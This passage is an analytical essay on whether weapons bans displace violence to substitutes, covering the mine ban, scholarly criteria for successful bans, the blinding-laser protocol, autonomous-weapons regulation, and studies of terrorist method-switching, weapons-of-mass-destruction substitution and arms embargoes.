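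Tollefsen and Evans concede that new technology does not necessarily reduce suffering but "may simply alter its form". Soldiers and civilians in Ukraine live with drones constantly overhead, and the fear resembles the fear of mines but is broader and more continuous. Tollefsen and Evans cite an estimate that drones cause 80 per cent of troop casualties in modern conflict. Little of this harm counts as displacement by the mine ban, because armies would have bought drones anyway. By the same reasoning, the ban deserves less credit for the decline of mines if technology had already made them useless.

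### The great powers and the return of production

Critics object that a treaty without the United States, Russia, China or India leaves out the armies that matter most. Supporters answer that waiting for those armies would have produced very little. In the mid-1990s the CCW, where every state had to agree, had managed only modest new limits on mines. Garbino and Anctil Avoine say that the treaty achieved "remarkable humanitarian and security gains" without the major powers. The American record up to 2024 supports their claim, but Russia's conduct in Ukraine does not. ABC News reported that the latest Landmine Monitor found new mine use by the governments of Russia, Myanmar, Iran, North Korea and Ukraine, of which only Ukraine belongs to the treaty.

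The return of production and buying is a more serious problem, because it involves countries that had kept the ban and one that had mostly followed it without joining. In 2025 the United States lifted its own ban on using mines, according to the Quaker lobbying group FCNL. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland, both now outside the treaty, plan to make millions of mines. Lithuania has also announced production plans. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) says that new use, production and acquisition contributed to the highest casualty total since 2020. New use can raise casualties immediately, but Finland and Poland have yet to make their mines, so their plans cannot have added to casualties in 2025.

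Supporters reply that these governments are making a military mistake. Garbino and Anctil Avoine point out that huge minefields did not stop the offensives in Iraq in 1991 and 2003 or in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 and 2023. Toombs says that both sides in Ukraine have broken through complex mine belts when they had enough equipment, training and coordination, and that attacks failed when they lacked these. But that means mines can hold up an attacker who lacks these, and a small country would be satisfied with that. Toombs accepts that mines can delay an advance but argues that the delay is worth little unless the defender exploits it. The governments that want mines say they need the time to bring up reinforcements.

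Supporters also worry that the reversals will weaken other bans. Toombs warns that if states abandon one treaty under pressure, the prohibitions on cluster munitions and chemical weapons may weaken too. Lithuania's departure from the cluster munitions treaty gives that warning some support, though fear of Russia could explain both that decision and its departure from the Mine Ban Treaty. Meanwhile, Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have recently joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Garbino and Anctil Avoine suspect that the states leaving it mainly want to show Russia that they will do whatever it takes. They add that mines are marginally useful in long trench wars, which few states are openly preparing to fight. Finland and Poland may be among those few.

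## The view that states ban only what they can replace

Finland and Poland gave up anti-personnel mines when they felt safe and left the treaty when they no longer did. Some scholars think most weapons bans depend on this kind of calculation, and that governments give up a weapon only if it is weak or something else can do its job. *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015) quotes a similar argument from M. W. Royse's 1928 book on aerial bombing. Royse wrote that the Hague Peace Conferences had kept high-explosive shells, mines and torpedoes lawful but condemned inefficient bullets and "perfectly useless free balloons". He concluded that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness".

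If Royse was right, bans lead armies to use substitutes, but whether a ban succeeds also depends on whether substitutes are available. Suppose a government would lose 5 units of military value by replacing one weapon with its best substitute, and 60 by replacing another. If signing a treaty on either weapon would gain it 20 units' worth of public approval and good relations with allies, it will sign a treaty on the first and refuse one on the second. The treaties in force would then mostly cover weapons that armies found easy to replace. Armies would switch almost completely to the replacements, so a ban would reduce harm only if the replacement was less harmful. Armies would not need to replace a useless weapon, but banning it would not prevent much harm either.

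### Watts's six criteria

Watts surveys thirteen kinds of weapon, from poison to nuclear bombs, and picks out six traits that he thinks affect whether states will accept a rule.

| Trait | How it affects a ban | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | States rarely give up a weapon that wins battles or reaches enemies that other weapons cannot | The submarine, which could get at the world's surface fleets, survived every attempt to restrict it |
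| Novelty | The record is mixed, but states sometimes restrict a new weapon early | In 1899 states banned bombing from balloons for five years; France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the renewal in 1907 |
| Deployment | Bans are easier before armies have bought the weapon in large numbers | Few states had usable stocks of biological weapons when the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned their use |
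| Medical compatibility | Wounds that field hospitals cannot treat make a ban easier | In 1980 states readily banned weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, such as glass |
| Disruptiveness | Weapons that threaten the military or social order tend to escape regulation | The crossbow spread despite the church's condemnation |
| Notoriety | Public revulsion makes a ban easier | Campaigners turned many governments against anti-personnel mines, although armies used them widely |

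By the eleventh century a crossbow bolt could reliably pierce the armour of the best-equipped knight, and the man who fired it needed little training. According to the usual account, a church council under Pope Innocent II condemned the weapon in 1139 as "deadly and odious to God". Watts mentions another interpretation, that the council was objecting to bets on archery contests, and says he is not qualified to judge between the two. If the council did mean to ban the crossbow, the ban failed. By the fourteenth century castle owners were requiring their tenants to own one, and some cities made ownership a condition of citizenship. Few other weapons of the time let an untrained townsman stop a knight, so the people the ban would have disarmed had few alternatives. Gunpowder weapons eventually replaced the crossbow on the battlefield.

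The submarine had a similar effect at sea, where it threatened the British surface fleet. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1922, delegates drafted a rule that a submarine must stop and search a merchant ship before seizing it, and must not sink it until the passengers and crew were safe. A submarine is vulnerable on the surface and has little room for prisoners, so obeying the rule would have removed most of its advantages. The American delegation received 400,000 letters and telegrams in favour of restraints and 4,000 against, but the treaty never took effect. Britain argued for a complete ban in London in 1930 but met opposition, especially from Japan, and the conference fell back on the 1922 rules. Many states accepted a similar rule in 1936, but no major naval power kept it in the Second World War. The Nuremberg tribunal convicted the German admiral Karl Dönitz of breaking it but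 did not punish him for that.

The letters show that notoriety alone cannot get rid of a weapon that navies badly want. Watts cites the military lawyer W. Hays Parks, who thought the drafters had tried to achieve through humanitarian rules what they could not achieve through arms control. However, Watts allows that politics, religion, timing and even personalities can outweigh the traits he identifies, and that states may accept limits on using a weapon they refuse to ban. For example, states agreed to restrict the use of incendiary weapons near civilians, but armies may still use them against enemy troops, partly because fire reaches soldiers in bunkers.

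### Other means for the same job

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, combined Watts's traits with a list of her own in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). She argues that a ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon is ineffective, familiar, unlikely to upset the social or military order, not yet adopted by any armed forces, and notorious enough to attract campaigners. It also helps if the weapon causes needless suffering by current medical standards, or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The rule should be clear and narrow, build on earlier regulation and have the support of committed states, and other countries should be able to spot violations. The remaining condition, which matters most for displacement, is that "other means exist for accomplishing a similar military objective".

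This condition is separate from effectiveness. A laser may be very good at disabling an enemy gunner, but an army that can disable the gunner with a rifle or a dazzler loses little by giving up the laser. Crootof thinks most failed bans covered weapons that were both extremely effective and, at the time, the only way to do a particular job. A government that can already do the job another way can sign without trusting its enemies very much, because it will not be helpless if they cheat.

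Crootof admits that the law can sometimes restrain effective weapons. She writes that gas has proved useful in many situations, yet the ban on it is among the more successful. In 2015 she named the mine ban as another possible exception, because the United States had promised in 2014 to stop making or buying banned mines. The United States has since lifted its ban on using them, which makes that exception less convincing.

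### The ban on blinding lasers

Blinding lasers are the best case for this theory, and both Watts and Crootof use them. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Doswald-Beck, who was deputy head of the ICRC's legal division, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. In January 1995, at the last round of talks before the treaty conference, 25 countries spoke in favour of a new protocol and only the United States opposed having one at all.

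American companies had been working on these weapons for the military since the mid-1970s, according to *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996). By some estimates the programmes had cost more than $400 million by 1995. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) lists five prototypes: Stingray, Outrider, Dazer, Cobra and the Laser Countermeasure System. The military sent Stingray and Dazer to the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them. The Laser Countermeasure System was closest to production. It weighed 42 pounds, fitted onto a rifle and, according to the US Army, could burn a human retina from 3,000 feet away. The Pentagon insisted that it was a weapon against optical equipment, not people. On 31 August 1995 the Pentagon approved a $16.8 million contract that included fifty prototypes, as part of a plan to buy about 2,500.

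The next day Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the United States would prohibit lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations. Human Rights Watch had publicised ten American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress had written to Perry in July. A Chinese company's leaflet at an arms fair that spring had advertised a portable laser "to injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. Governments that had dismissed the danger as remote could now see such weapons coming to market. They adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995.

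The first article of the protocol on blinding lasers covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if that is only one of their combat functions. It protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. States must also take all feasible precautions, including training their troops, to avoid permanently blinding people with other lasers. The protocol exempts blindness caused as a side effect, including by lasers used against optical equipment. It defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, seriously disabling loss of sight, with vision below 20/200 when measured using both eyes.

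The wording leaves large gaps. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports that during the 1991 Gulf War an American soldier holding a rangefinder to his left eye saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker and went blind. The first article would not cover a laser designed only to injure people looking through rangefinders or other instruments that enhance their vision. Losing the sight of one eye would not normally meet the definition of blindness either. The ICRC had proposed a much simpler rule, that "blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited", but several governments would not accept it. Human Rights Watch thought Perry's wording, which was similar to the first article's, had been chosen so that every existing American programme could continue.

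The United States stopped developing the Laser Countermeasure System, the best-known programme, in October 1996 under pressure from opponents of blinding, according to *Laser blinding weapons*, a page on the website LaserPointerSafety.com. The Army's lawyers had argued in 1994 that a ban on weapons designed or intended solely to blind would not cover this system, so the decision to stop suggests that the ban had some effect beyond its wording. In another memorandum, written shortly after the protocol was adopted, Army lawyers claimed that states had meant to ban only the mass blinding of soldiers. Peters reports that Perry rejected this interpretation and said that the rule also protected individual soldiers.

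### What armies used instead

Dazzlers are the obvious substitute for blinding lasers. In 2006 American troops at checkpoints in Iraq used them against drivers who ignored warnings. In 2018 the manufacturer B.E. Meyers announced that the US Marine Corps would buy 1,653 of its dazzlers. The likely alternative at a checkpoint was gunfire, so the dazzler may have replaced bullets rather than blinding lasers. That would be a benefit, but not necessarily a result of the ban, because commanders would have wanted a way to stop cars without killing the drivers even if blinding lasers had been legal.

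In 1995 some eye doctors and physicists doubted that anyone could build a laser that blinds only temporarily. A beam that dazzles at long range may do permanent damage closer up, and smoke or dust makes the right power hard to judge. Makers have tried to solve this with rangefinders that adjust the beam to the distance, but the risk did not disappear, and American forces in Iraq reported accidental eye injuries among their own troops. Still, occasional injuries from dazzlers do less harm than widespread use of weapons meant to blind would. Charles Dunlap feared that soldiers who could not blind their enemies would kill them instead. That would matter more, but it remains hypothetical.

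The protocol does not prohibit lasers that destroy targets, and some have gone into service. Israel's defence ministry said in May 2025 that its forces had shot down enemy drones with lasers during the war that began in 2023. The ministry delivered a more powerful system, Iron Beam, to the armed forces that December. Armies want these weapons for shooting down drones and rockets, so they are not really substitutes for blinding lasers. But governments would probably have refused a ban that covered them.

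Pilots are also still exposed to lasers. In July 2025 Germany accused a Chinese warship of aiming a laser at a German surveillance plane over the Red Sea, which China denied. That November Britain's defence secretary, John Healey, said the Russian ship Yantar had pointed lasers at Royal Air Force pilots near Scotland. Neither government said anyone had gone permanently blind. Even if both accusations are true, they do not establish a breach of the protocol, because the lasers could have been dazzlers or rangefinders, which it does not ban.

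### Two explanations for the laser ban

Human Rights Watch, which helped win the ban on blinding lasers, considers it proof that states can prohibit a dangerous weapon before it spreads. Its *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) argues that governments acted out of concern for civilians, moral revulsion and fear that terrorists would get the weapon. It also says that stigma from the ban may explain why nobody, including states outside the protocol, has used blinding lasers since. Human Rights Watch wanted governments to ban autonomous weapons before they spread, too.

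The campaign explains the timing better than Crootof's theory does. In January 1995 the United States opposed any protocol, and by September it supported one. By then, American forces had attracted embarrassing publicity and angry letters from Congress, and a Chinese competitor had appeared. American forces had not acquired a new substitute in those eight months, and no battle had shown the weapon to be useless. If governments banned whatever they could do without, the United States could have agreed years earlier.

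Crootof's theory does better at explaining what the protocol says. Perry called lasers "absolutely vital to our modern military", and many governments insisted on protecting their use for finding ranges and guiding weapons. Like Dunlap, Crootof finds it odd that the protocol still allows lasers that kill. Such a rule makes sense if negotiators were looking for the part of laser technology they could most easily give up, and compassion alone is unlikely to have produced it.

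A comparison with mines also supports her view. The conference that adopted the laser protocol had met mainly to strengthen the rules on mines, and Doswald-Beck says that mines were far more in the public eye. Yet the delegates banned blinding lasers that autumn but deadlocked on mines. The procedures were the same, so the weapons themselves probably explain the different outcomes. Armies had laid mines for decades and built tactics around them, while almost nobody depended on blinding lasers. Campaigning won over a reluctant Pentagon on lasers, where the military had little to lose, but it could not win over the whole conference on mines.

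Human Rights Watch describes a motive that a theory about substitutes can easily miss. If poor armies and insurgents were going to get a weapon anyway, a strong state might prefer that nobody had it. The state could then want to ban even a useful weapon with no close substitute, provided the weapon would help its enemies more. Weaker parties would then lose more from the ban. In the case of blinding lasers, experts at the ICRC's meetings predicted that rich countries would have them to themselves for at most 20 or 30 years. The ICRC expected a mass-produced one to cost no more than an ordinary rifle, although the Pentagon's first ones were going to cost $85,000 to $100,000 each.

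Both sides treat the protocol as a rare ban on a weapon that armies had not yet used. When it took effect, the ICRC said this had not happened since 1868, according to a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). But a 1997 CIA document, quoted in *Laser blinding weapons*, says that Iranian soldiers suffered more than 4,000 documented eye casualties from Iraqi lasers in the war of 1980 to 1988. The CIA thought this indicated that Iraq had deliberately used some of the lasers to injure people. If so, at least one army had already used the weapon and had some interest in it, and the early ban looks less unusual. It is unclear from this figure how many of those soldiers went blind or whether the injuries helped Iraq win any battles.

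### Whether the theory is circular

The idea that states ban only useless weapons is hard to disprove if the ban itself counts as evidence that a weapon was useless. To test the idea properly, we have to judge a weapon's value without relying on whether it was banned. This is easy for submarines, which navies used to sink large numbers of ships, but harder for a weapon that armies gave up before they had used it much.

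For blinding lasers, there is some independent evidence. The US military cancelled laser projects in 1983 and 1986, long before any ban. In September 1995 Human Rights Watch concluded, from interviews with people deeply involved in the American programmes, that the weapons' military value was "very limited". They were heavy, expensive and unreliable, and they added little on a battlefield full of long-range precision weapons. In 1994 an American general complained that the country had spent hundreds of millions of dollars without fielding any, apart from two systems sent to the Gulf and later dismantled.

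However, Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban, which gave it a strong incentive to call the weapon useless. Peters cites American military studies that called such weapons "highly effective force multipliers", meaning that they would make other forces more effective, but those studies may be biased too, because they supported developing the weapon. Worries about blinding and legal trouble had also slowed the programmes, so stigma, which the theory says mattered less, partly explains the failure to field a laser in twenty years. On balance, even without relying on the protocol, the cancelled projects and the lack of combat use by American forces suggest that the weapon had modest value.

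The theory explains the ban on gas less well. Watts says chemical weapons "never appeared to offer sufficient military advantage", and uses this to explain why states banned them. Crootof says the weapons proved useful many times and treats their ban as an exception. The two scholars largely agree about what makes a ban succeed, but they disagree about whether gas was useful. If experts can decide how useful a weapon was after they know whether its ban succeeded, the theory will fit almost any outcome.

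Some of the other conditions are no more independent of the outcome. Crootof calls states' commitment the best indicator that a ban will succeed, but that is close to saying that states keep the bans they want to keep. Watts admits that his argument about deployment is tenuous, because governments avoid buying weapons they expect to be illegal. There are also too few cases to test the conditions. Crootof's combined list has twelve conditions and Watts's survey has thirteen kinds of weapon, so one can explain every outcome by adjusting the importance of each condition. The claim about other means is the most useful part, because people can check it in advance by asking soldiers what they would use instead and testing whether it works.

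### What Watts and Crootof expect for autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons offer a fairer test, because both scholars made predictions before governments had decided anything. Crootof concluded in 2015 that only one of her conditions, an active campaign, favoured a ban. She wrote that armies were already using weapons with some autonomy and had no equally good substitute, because these weapons could react faster than any person or work where no person could survive. Outsiders would also struggle to detect violations. They disagreed, for example, about how much a South Korean sentry gun could do without its operator.

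Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, also thought states were unlikely to accept a ban or a widely ratified rule soon. But he attributed this largely to uncertainty about whether the weapons were effective, while Crootof thought some had already proved effective. Ten years later there is still no treaty, so both were right about the near term. This is weak support for the theory, because the CCW works by consensus and a few determined governments can block a treaty for many other reasons.

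Human Rights Watch accepted that blinding lasers "would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare" and that autonomous weapons might transform it, but argued that this difference made an early ban more urgent. Crootof replied that the same difference makes governments less willing to agree to one. Both can be right, since a weapon's potential to transform warfare may make a ban both more necessary and harder to achieve.

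Crootof argued that a treaty covering only machines that reason like people would let states keep everything they have, while states that own simpler systems already in service would refuse to join a treaty that covered those. She therefore recommended regulating how armies use autonomous weapons, under a general treaty to which states could add more specific rules over time.

Crootof's later work makes comparisons with past bans look less reliable. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018), she argues that treating autonomous systems simply as weapons plays down their capacity for independent action, and that they may be networks or software rather than single objects. Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, describes the likely law as "a positive obligation to retain meaningful human control", not a ban on a category of weapon. Under such a rule, an army could keep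 its missiles, drones and sensors but would need people to do some of the work that software might otherwise do. Whether it had an adequate substitute for the software would depend on how well people could do that work in the time available.

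## Studies that measured whether attackers switch methods

All three views depend on how readily people who lose one means of violence take up another. The best measurements are of terrorists, because newspapers report their attacks individually and governments introduced defences against them on known dates. Fewer studies cover states that might swap one weapon of mass destruction for another, and governments fighting civil wars under an arms embargo.

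### Metal detectors and embassy walls

American airports installed metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. Using US aviation records for 1961 to 1976, William Landes (1978) estimated that without the detectors there would have been at least 2.7 more American hijackings every quarter. Gaibulloev and Sandler (*What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, 2019) call his study a landmark but point out that it missed the detectors' unintended effects. Landes counted only hijackings, so he could not tell whether would-be hijackers had done something else instead.

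In 1993, Enders and Sandler tested whether attackers switch methods. They used ITERATE, a database of terrorist attacks in which the attackers, victims or location involve more than one country, to count the attacks of each kind in every quarter from 1968 to 1988. They then fitted a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts the number of attacks of each kind from the recent numbers of every kind. Each policy is represented by a variable that changes from 0 to 1 when the policy starts. If there are more kidnappings from that quarter on than earlier attacks would predict, the variable's coefficient measures the difference.

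The method gives both a short-run and a long-run estimate, because a change in one quarter carries over into the next. A simplified equation for a single kind of attack shows how:

attacks this quarter = a + b × attacks last quarter + c × policy

The short-run effect of the policy is c, and the long-run effect is c ÷ (1 − b). If c is 4 and b is 0.2, the policy adds four attacks in its first quarter and eventually adds five a quarter.

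The estimates for metal detectors are similar to this example. According to Gaibulloev and Sandler, detectors at airports worldwide cut hijackings by just over twelve a quarter but raised other kinds of hostage-taking by about four a quarter in the short run and just over five in the long run. If all these incidents did equal harm, the displacement rate would be about 0.33 at first and a little over 0.4 later. The 1993 study also found more assassinations but fewer incidents involving diplomats, and the drop in diplomatic incidents would count as diffusion of benefits.

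The incidents differed in how much harm they did, however. Before 2001 most hijackings hurt few people or none. Gaibulloev and Sandler report an updated estimate that the detectors raised the number of attacks with casualties by 8.83 a quarter in the short run and 12.38 in the long run. Since these attacks increased overall, the displacement rate measured in attacks with casualties must have been above 1. The policy therefore looks harmful by this measure, although it looks fairly successful when measured by hostage incidents. Enders has described the switch out of hijacking as one-for-one, according to the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*. That rate is much higher than the hostage-taking figures imply, so he was presumably counting more kinds of attack.

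The 1993 study found that after the United States fortified its embassies, attackers carried out fewer barricade missions, in which they seize a building and hold the people inside, but more assassinations. Enders and Sandler (2001), in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*, explain that attacks on embassies had usually injured nobody, whereas the assassins killed staff who had left the secure grounds. They advise governments to steer attackers towards less harmful methods while making every method harder at once.

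Sometimes attackers switch to less harmful methods. In April 1986 American aircraft bombed Libya in response to a bombing at a Berlin discotheque. Attacks on American and British interests surged, and then attacks that needed a lot of people and money became rarer for a while as terrorists turned to threats and hoaxes. The average number of incidents did not change overall, so Gaibulloev and Sandler think the terrorists had brought forward attacks they were planning for later. A researcher could therefore conclude that the raid had backfired or that it had worked, depending on whether they looked only at the first few months or only at the following year.

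All these estimates share two weaknesses. The policy variable also captures any other lasting change that began in the same quarter, so if new groups that preferred kidnapping appeared in 1973, the model would attribute their kidnappings to the metal detectors. The database leaves out purely domestic attacks and guerrilla attacks on military targets. Omitting the guerrilla attacks matters here because weapons bans mostly restrict what fighters use against each other.

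### Agreements without barriers

Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990), in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, applied a similar but simpler method to UN resolutions against hijacking from 1969 and 1970, a convention protecting diplomats that took effect in 1977, and resolutions against hostage-taking from 1985. They found that these agreements had no discernible effect on terrorism, and noted that governments have incentives to break such promises. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) separately compared four American policies: metal detectors, embassy security, the Reagan administration's laws on terrorism and the raid on Libya. They judged metal detectors the most successful.

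The contrast between detectors and agreements is striking, but unlike a weapons treaty, these agreements asked governments to prevent and punish other people's attacks. The hijackers had promised nothing, so their behaviour shows how little a rule may matter to people who never accepted it. It is weaker evidence of how governments behave when they accept limits on their own weapons.

The evidence on punishment under national law is also mixed. Gaibulloev and Sandler report that Landes found fewer hijackings when hijackers were more likely to be caught and faced longer sentences. But a later review, using a different version of his model, found that harsher punishment had no clear effect.

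### What the pooled results can bear

For their review, *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven evaluations of counterterrorism measures that met their standard of rigour, apart from three medical studies that they set aside. Five of the seven covered airport security. After the new security measures, hijackings fell by an average of 6.3 per period and other kinds of attack rose by 6.8 (95 per cent confidence interval 3.7 to 9.8). When Lum and colleagues pooled all the findings on airport security, the average change was −0.96 (interval −2.9 to 1.0), so they could not rule out that the measures had no effect.

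The averages do not support dividing 6.8 by 6.3 to get a displacement rate of 1.08, which would suggest that other attacks replaced every prevented hijacking. Suppose hijackings fall by six while kidnappings and assassinations each rise by three. Other attacks have replaced all six hijackings, but the average rise in the other two categories is only three, so dividing the averages would give a rate of one half. Some of the categories also overlap, since a kidnapping in which someone dies can count as both a hostage-taking and an attack with deaths. One study counted attacks by the month, while the others counted by the quarter. Lum and colleagues say that their pooled figures are only illustrative.

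Enders and Sandler wrote or co-wrote three of the five airport studies in the review, so it is not much of an independent check on their work either. CrimeSolutions, a US government website that rates crime policies, lists airport screening as "promising" against hijacking but warns that the results may not apply to today's airports. Four of the five studies used data from before 1989.

The review weakens the claim about embassies. Across all the findings on fortifying embassies and protecting diplomats, attacks fell by an average of 0.45 per period, with an interval from −2.2 to 1.3. Lum and colleagues found no pattern in which kinds of attack rose and which fell. A shift from sieges to assassinations is plausible, but the evidence for it depends on a few estimates by the same researchers. The review also describes a result from the 1990 work that its summary leaves out. A UN resolution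 against hijacking appeared to reduce hijackings only when airports also had metal detectors, so the detectors may explain the entire reduction.

### Following the same groups

Criminologists generally expect less switching than economists do. They point out that each kind of crime takes particular skills, contacts and opportunities, and that someone who can commit one kind may be unable or unwilling to commit another. Worldwide totals are a poor test of switching, because kidnappings can rise when groups that never hijacked a plane take up kidnapping.

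Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, avoided this problem by following only groups that had attacked aviation before airports installed metal detectors. They used another database, the Global Terrorism Database, to look for changes in the groups' methods, targets and weapons. They found a "complex set" of effects, with displacement in some categories and diffusion of benefits in others. This is a better test of switching than the earlier ones, and its results are more mixed than either the economists' model or the criminologists' reply to it would suggest.

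Other studies of this kind found even less displacement. Hsu (2011), in *Unstoppable?*, tested three physical security measures and found mostly no displacement. *Incorporating Ideas of Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* examined American government action against animal rights and environmental extremists and found no sign that it had pushed either the extremists or non-violent activists into other offences. However, these extremists differ greatly from an army at war, and their campaigns were small.

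The largest challenge concerns the security measures that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018) used the same kind of model as Enders and Sandler to study attacks from 1994 to 2013. Attacks on American targets fell by a statistically significant amount both inside the United States and abroad. If tighter security at home had displaced violence, attacks abroad should have risen.

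Hsu and colleagues argue that most groups hostile to the United States were fighting local wars and mainly attacked non-American targets near home. Only a handful had ever operated in another country. The rest had not been attacking inside the United States, so they had no attacks to replace when it became harder to reach.

Gaibulloev and Sandler, writing about the same period, say instead that stronger border security moved transnational attacks from North America and Europe to the Middle East, Africa and Asia. Both accounts could be right, because Hsu and colleagues counted only attacks on American targets, while the regional studies counted attacks on targets of any nationality. An attacker who gave up on attacking New York and bombed a hotel full of Europeans in Asia would appear only in the regional figures.

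However, neither side can isolate the effect of security. Gaibulloev and Sandler acknowledge that there are no adequate data on countries' defensive spending, so researchers have to infer the shift from its timing. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq began at about the same time and could alone have drawn attacks to those regions. The United States was also going after al-Qaeda's leaders, camps and money, which may have contributed, along with better security, to the fall that Hsu and colleagues found.

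### Whether poor states swap one weapon of mass destruction for another

American officials in the 1980s often called chemical and biological weapons a "poor man's atomic bomb", a cheap alternative for countries that could not get nuclear weapons. If they were right, a treaty that kept a weaker state from getting one of these weapons would tend to make it seek another.

*Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?* (Horowitz and Narang, 2014) tested whether states substitute between nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, using data on weapons programmes from 1945 to 2000. It used hazard models, which estimate how likely a state without a programme is to start one in a given year. States trying to get one of these weapons were more likely to pursue the others as well, so at that stage the weapons were complements. But states that already had nuclear weapons almost never began a chemical or biological programme.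 Horowitz and Narang concluded that having nuclear weapons satisfied the demand for the other two.

Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, argues that this second finding is an artefact of the method. A state that already has chemical weapons cannot start trying to get them, so the model excludes it. In Horowitz and Narang's data, every nuclear power already had chemical weapons when it got the bomb. None of them could start a programme, which looked like a complete lack of interest in the results. Most of these states then kept their chemical weapons for a long time, which they would hardly have done if the bomb had made those weapons redundant.

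Poor Toulabi also traced reports of each programme to their original source and found that many were unverifiable claims, often from the US government, that later authors had repeated until they looked like facts. He then reran the same models with his own, shorter list of programmes. The hazard ratios below come from the models without control variables.

| Position of the state | Programme it might start | Horowitz and Narang | Poor Toulabi |
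|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to get nuclear weapons | Chemical | 8.0 | 3.1 (not significant) |
| Has nuclear weapons | Chemical | Almost 0 | 2.4 (not significant) |
| Trying to get chemical weapons | Nuclear | 19.9 | 6.0 |
| Has chemical weapons | Nuclear | 38.2 | 27.7 |

If any of these weapons satisfied the demand for another, we would expect a ratio below 1, but with the new data the table has none. States that had chemical weapons were far more likely to pursue nuclear ones, probably because the same enemies and ambitions led them to both. Wealth made no substantive difference to the likelihood of pursuing any of the three, which doesn't fit the idea that chemical and biological weapons are a poor state's substitute for nuclear ones. The exact ratios are unreliable because there are so few cases. In Horowitz and Narang's data, only six countries ever pursued nuclear and chemical weapons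 at the same time.

In Poor Toulabi's models with control variables, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had a hazard ratio of 0.09 for starting a chemical weapons programme, a reduction of about 91 per cent. The reductions for members of the biological and nuclear weapons treaties were 79 and 78 per cent. The treaties can explain only part of these reductions, because states that do not want a weapon are the most likely to renounce it. Each weapon's model includes only the treaty on that weapon, so the results do not show whether states that gave up chemical weapons became more interested in nuclear or biological ones. The general tendency to pursue these weapons together makes that less likely.

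### Arms embargoes and civil wars

Arms embargoes come closer to a real loss of weapons, because they can leave a government at war short of arms. In *Successful or Counterproductive Coercion?*, Hultman and Peksen (2017) combined data on battle deaths in all of Africa's internal armed conflicts from 1989 to 2005 with records of sanctions. Imposed arms embargoes tended to reduce violence, while economic sanctions and threats of either measure tended to increase it. If threats increase violence because fighters rush to use their advantage before supplies run out, a long public negotiation over a weapon could carry a similar risk.

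Counts of battle deaths exclude attacks on civilians, so they miss cases where a government switches from fighting rebels to attacking villagers. *Embargoes, weapons, and violence* (Jadoon and Early, 2024) looked for this switch in countries around the world between 1989 and 2004. It found that when an embargo weakened a government's forces, the government relied more on violence against civilians to deal with threats at home. The effect was smaller when suppliers outside the embargo made up the shortfall. An embargo may therefore put civilians in more danger when it succeeds in reducing a government's supply of weapons.

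The two studies cover nearly the same years, and together they suggest that embargoes can shift violence from the battlefield to civilians. They do not provide a displacement rate, because they measure different kinds of violence in different sets of countries. Governments also choose where to impose embargoes, and they may choose wars in which the violence was about to change anyway.

The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022), in an overview of sanctions research, considers arms embargoes the best example of the kind of sanction most likely to succeed in civil wars, but says that states can usually evade sanctions by getting what they need from third parties. Armed groups are even harder to influence. Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions Against Non-State Armed Actors* explains that they rely less on key allies who could pressure them, and that complying can do them serious harm.

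An arms embargo is also broader than a weapons ban because it restricts every kind of imported weapon at once, much like a cut to an army's whole budget. A government that loses only its cluster munitions can still buy shells to replace them, so it has less reason to turn to terrorising villages. Bans on a single weapon should therefore cause more switching between weapons than embargoes do, and less switching from attacking soldiers to attacking civilians.

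### A barrier and a promise

A treaty relies mainly on the consent of those who could commit the act it forbids, whereas a metal detector can find a gun even if the person carrying it rejects the rule against hijacking. How much of this evidence applies to treaties depends on who is giving up the weapon and whether anything besides the rule hinders its use.

The 1990 findings are the nearest guide to how an armed group that has not accepted any ban would respond. They suggest that a rule alone would change little, so the group would keep its weapon and there would be neither a benefit nor displacement. But treaties that also eliminate stockpiles, factories and exports make the weapon physically harder to get, even for groups that reject them. These measures work rather like metal detectors, so they are the part of a treaty most likely to cause the kind of switching seen after 1973. Improvised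 mines are the obvious example to check.

A government that keeps its promise gives up the weapon completely. It also has advantages that the hijackers of 1973 lacked. It takes part in the negotiations, chooses when to join and may have years to destroy its stocks, so it can buy and test a replacement before it gives up the old weapon. An army might therefore switch more fully than a terrorist group does. Neither the terrorism studies nor the embargo studies show whether this is true, because the terrorism studies cover small groups with little money and the embargo studies cover governments that had not agreed to disarm.

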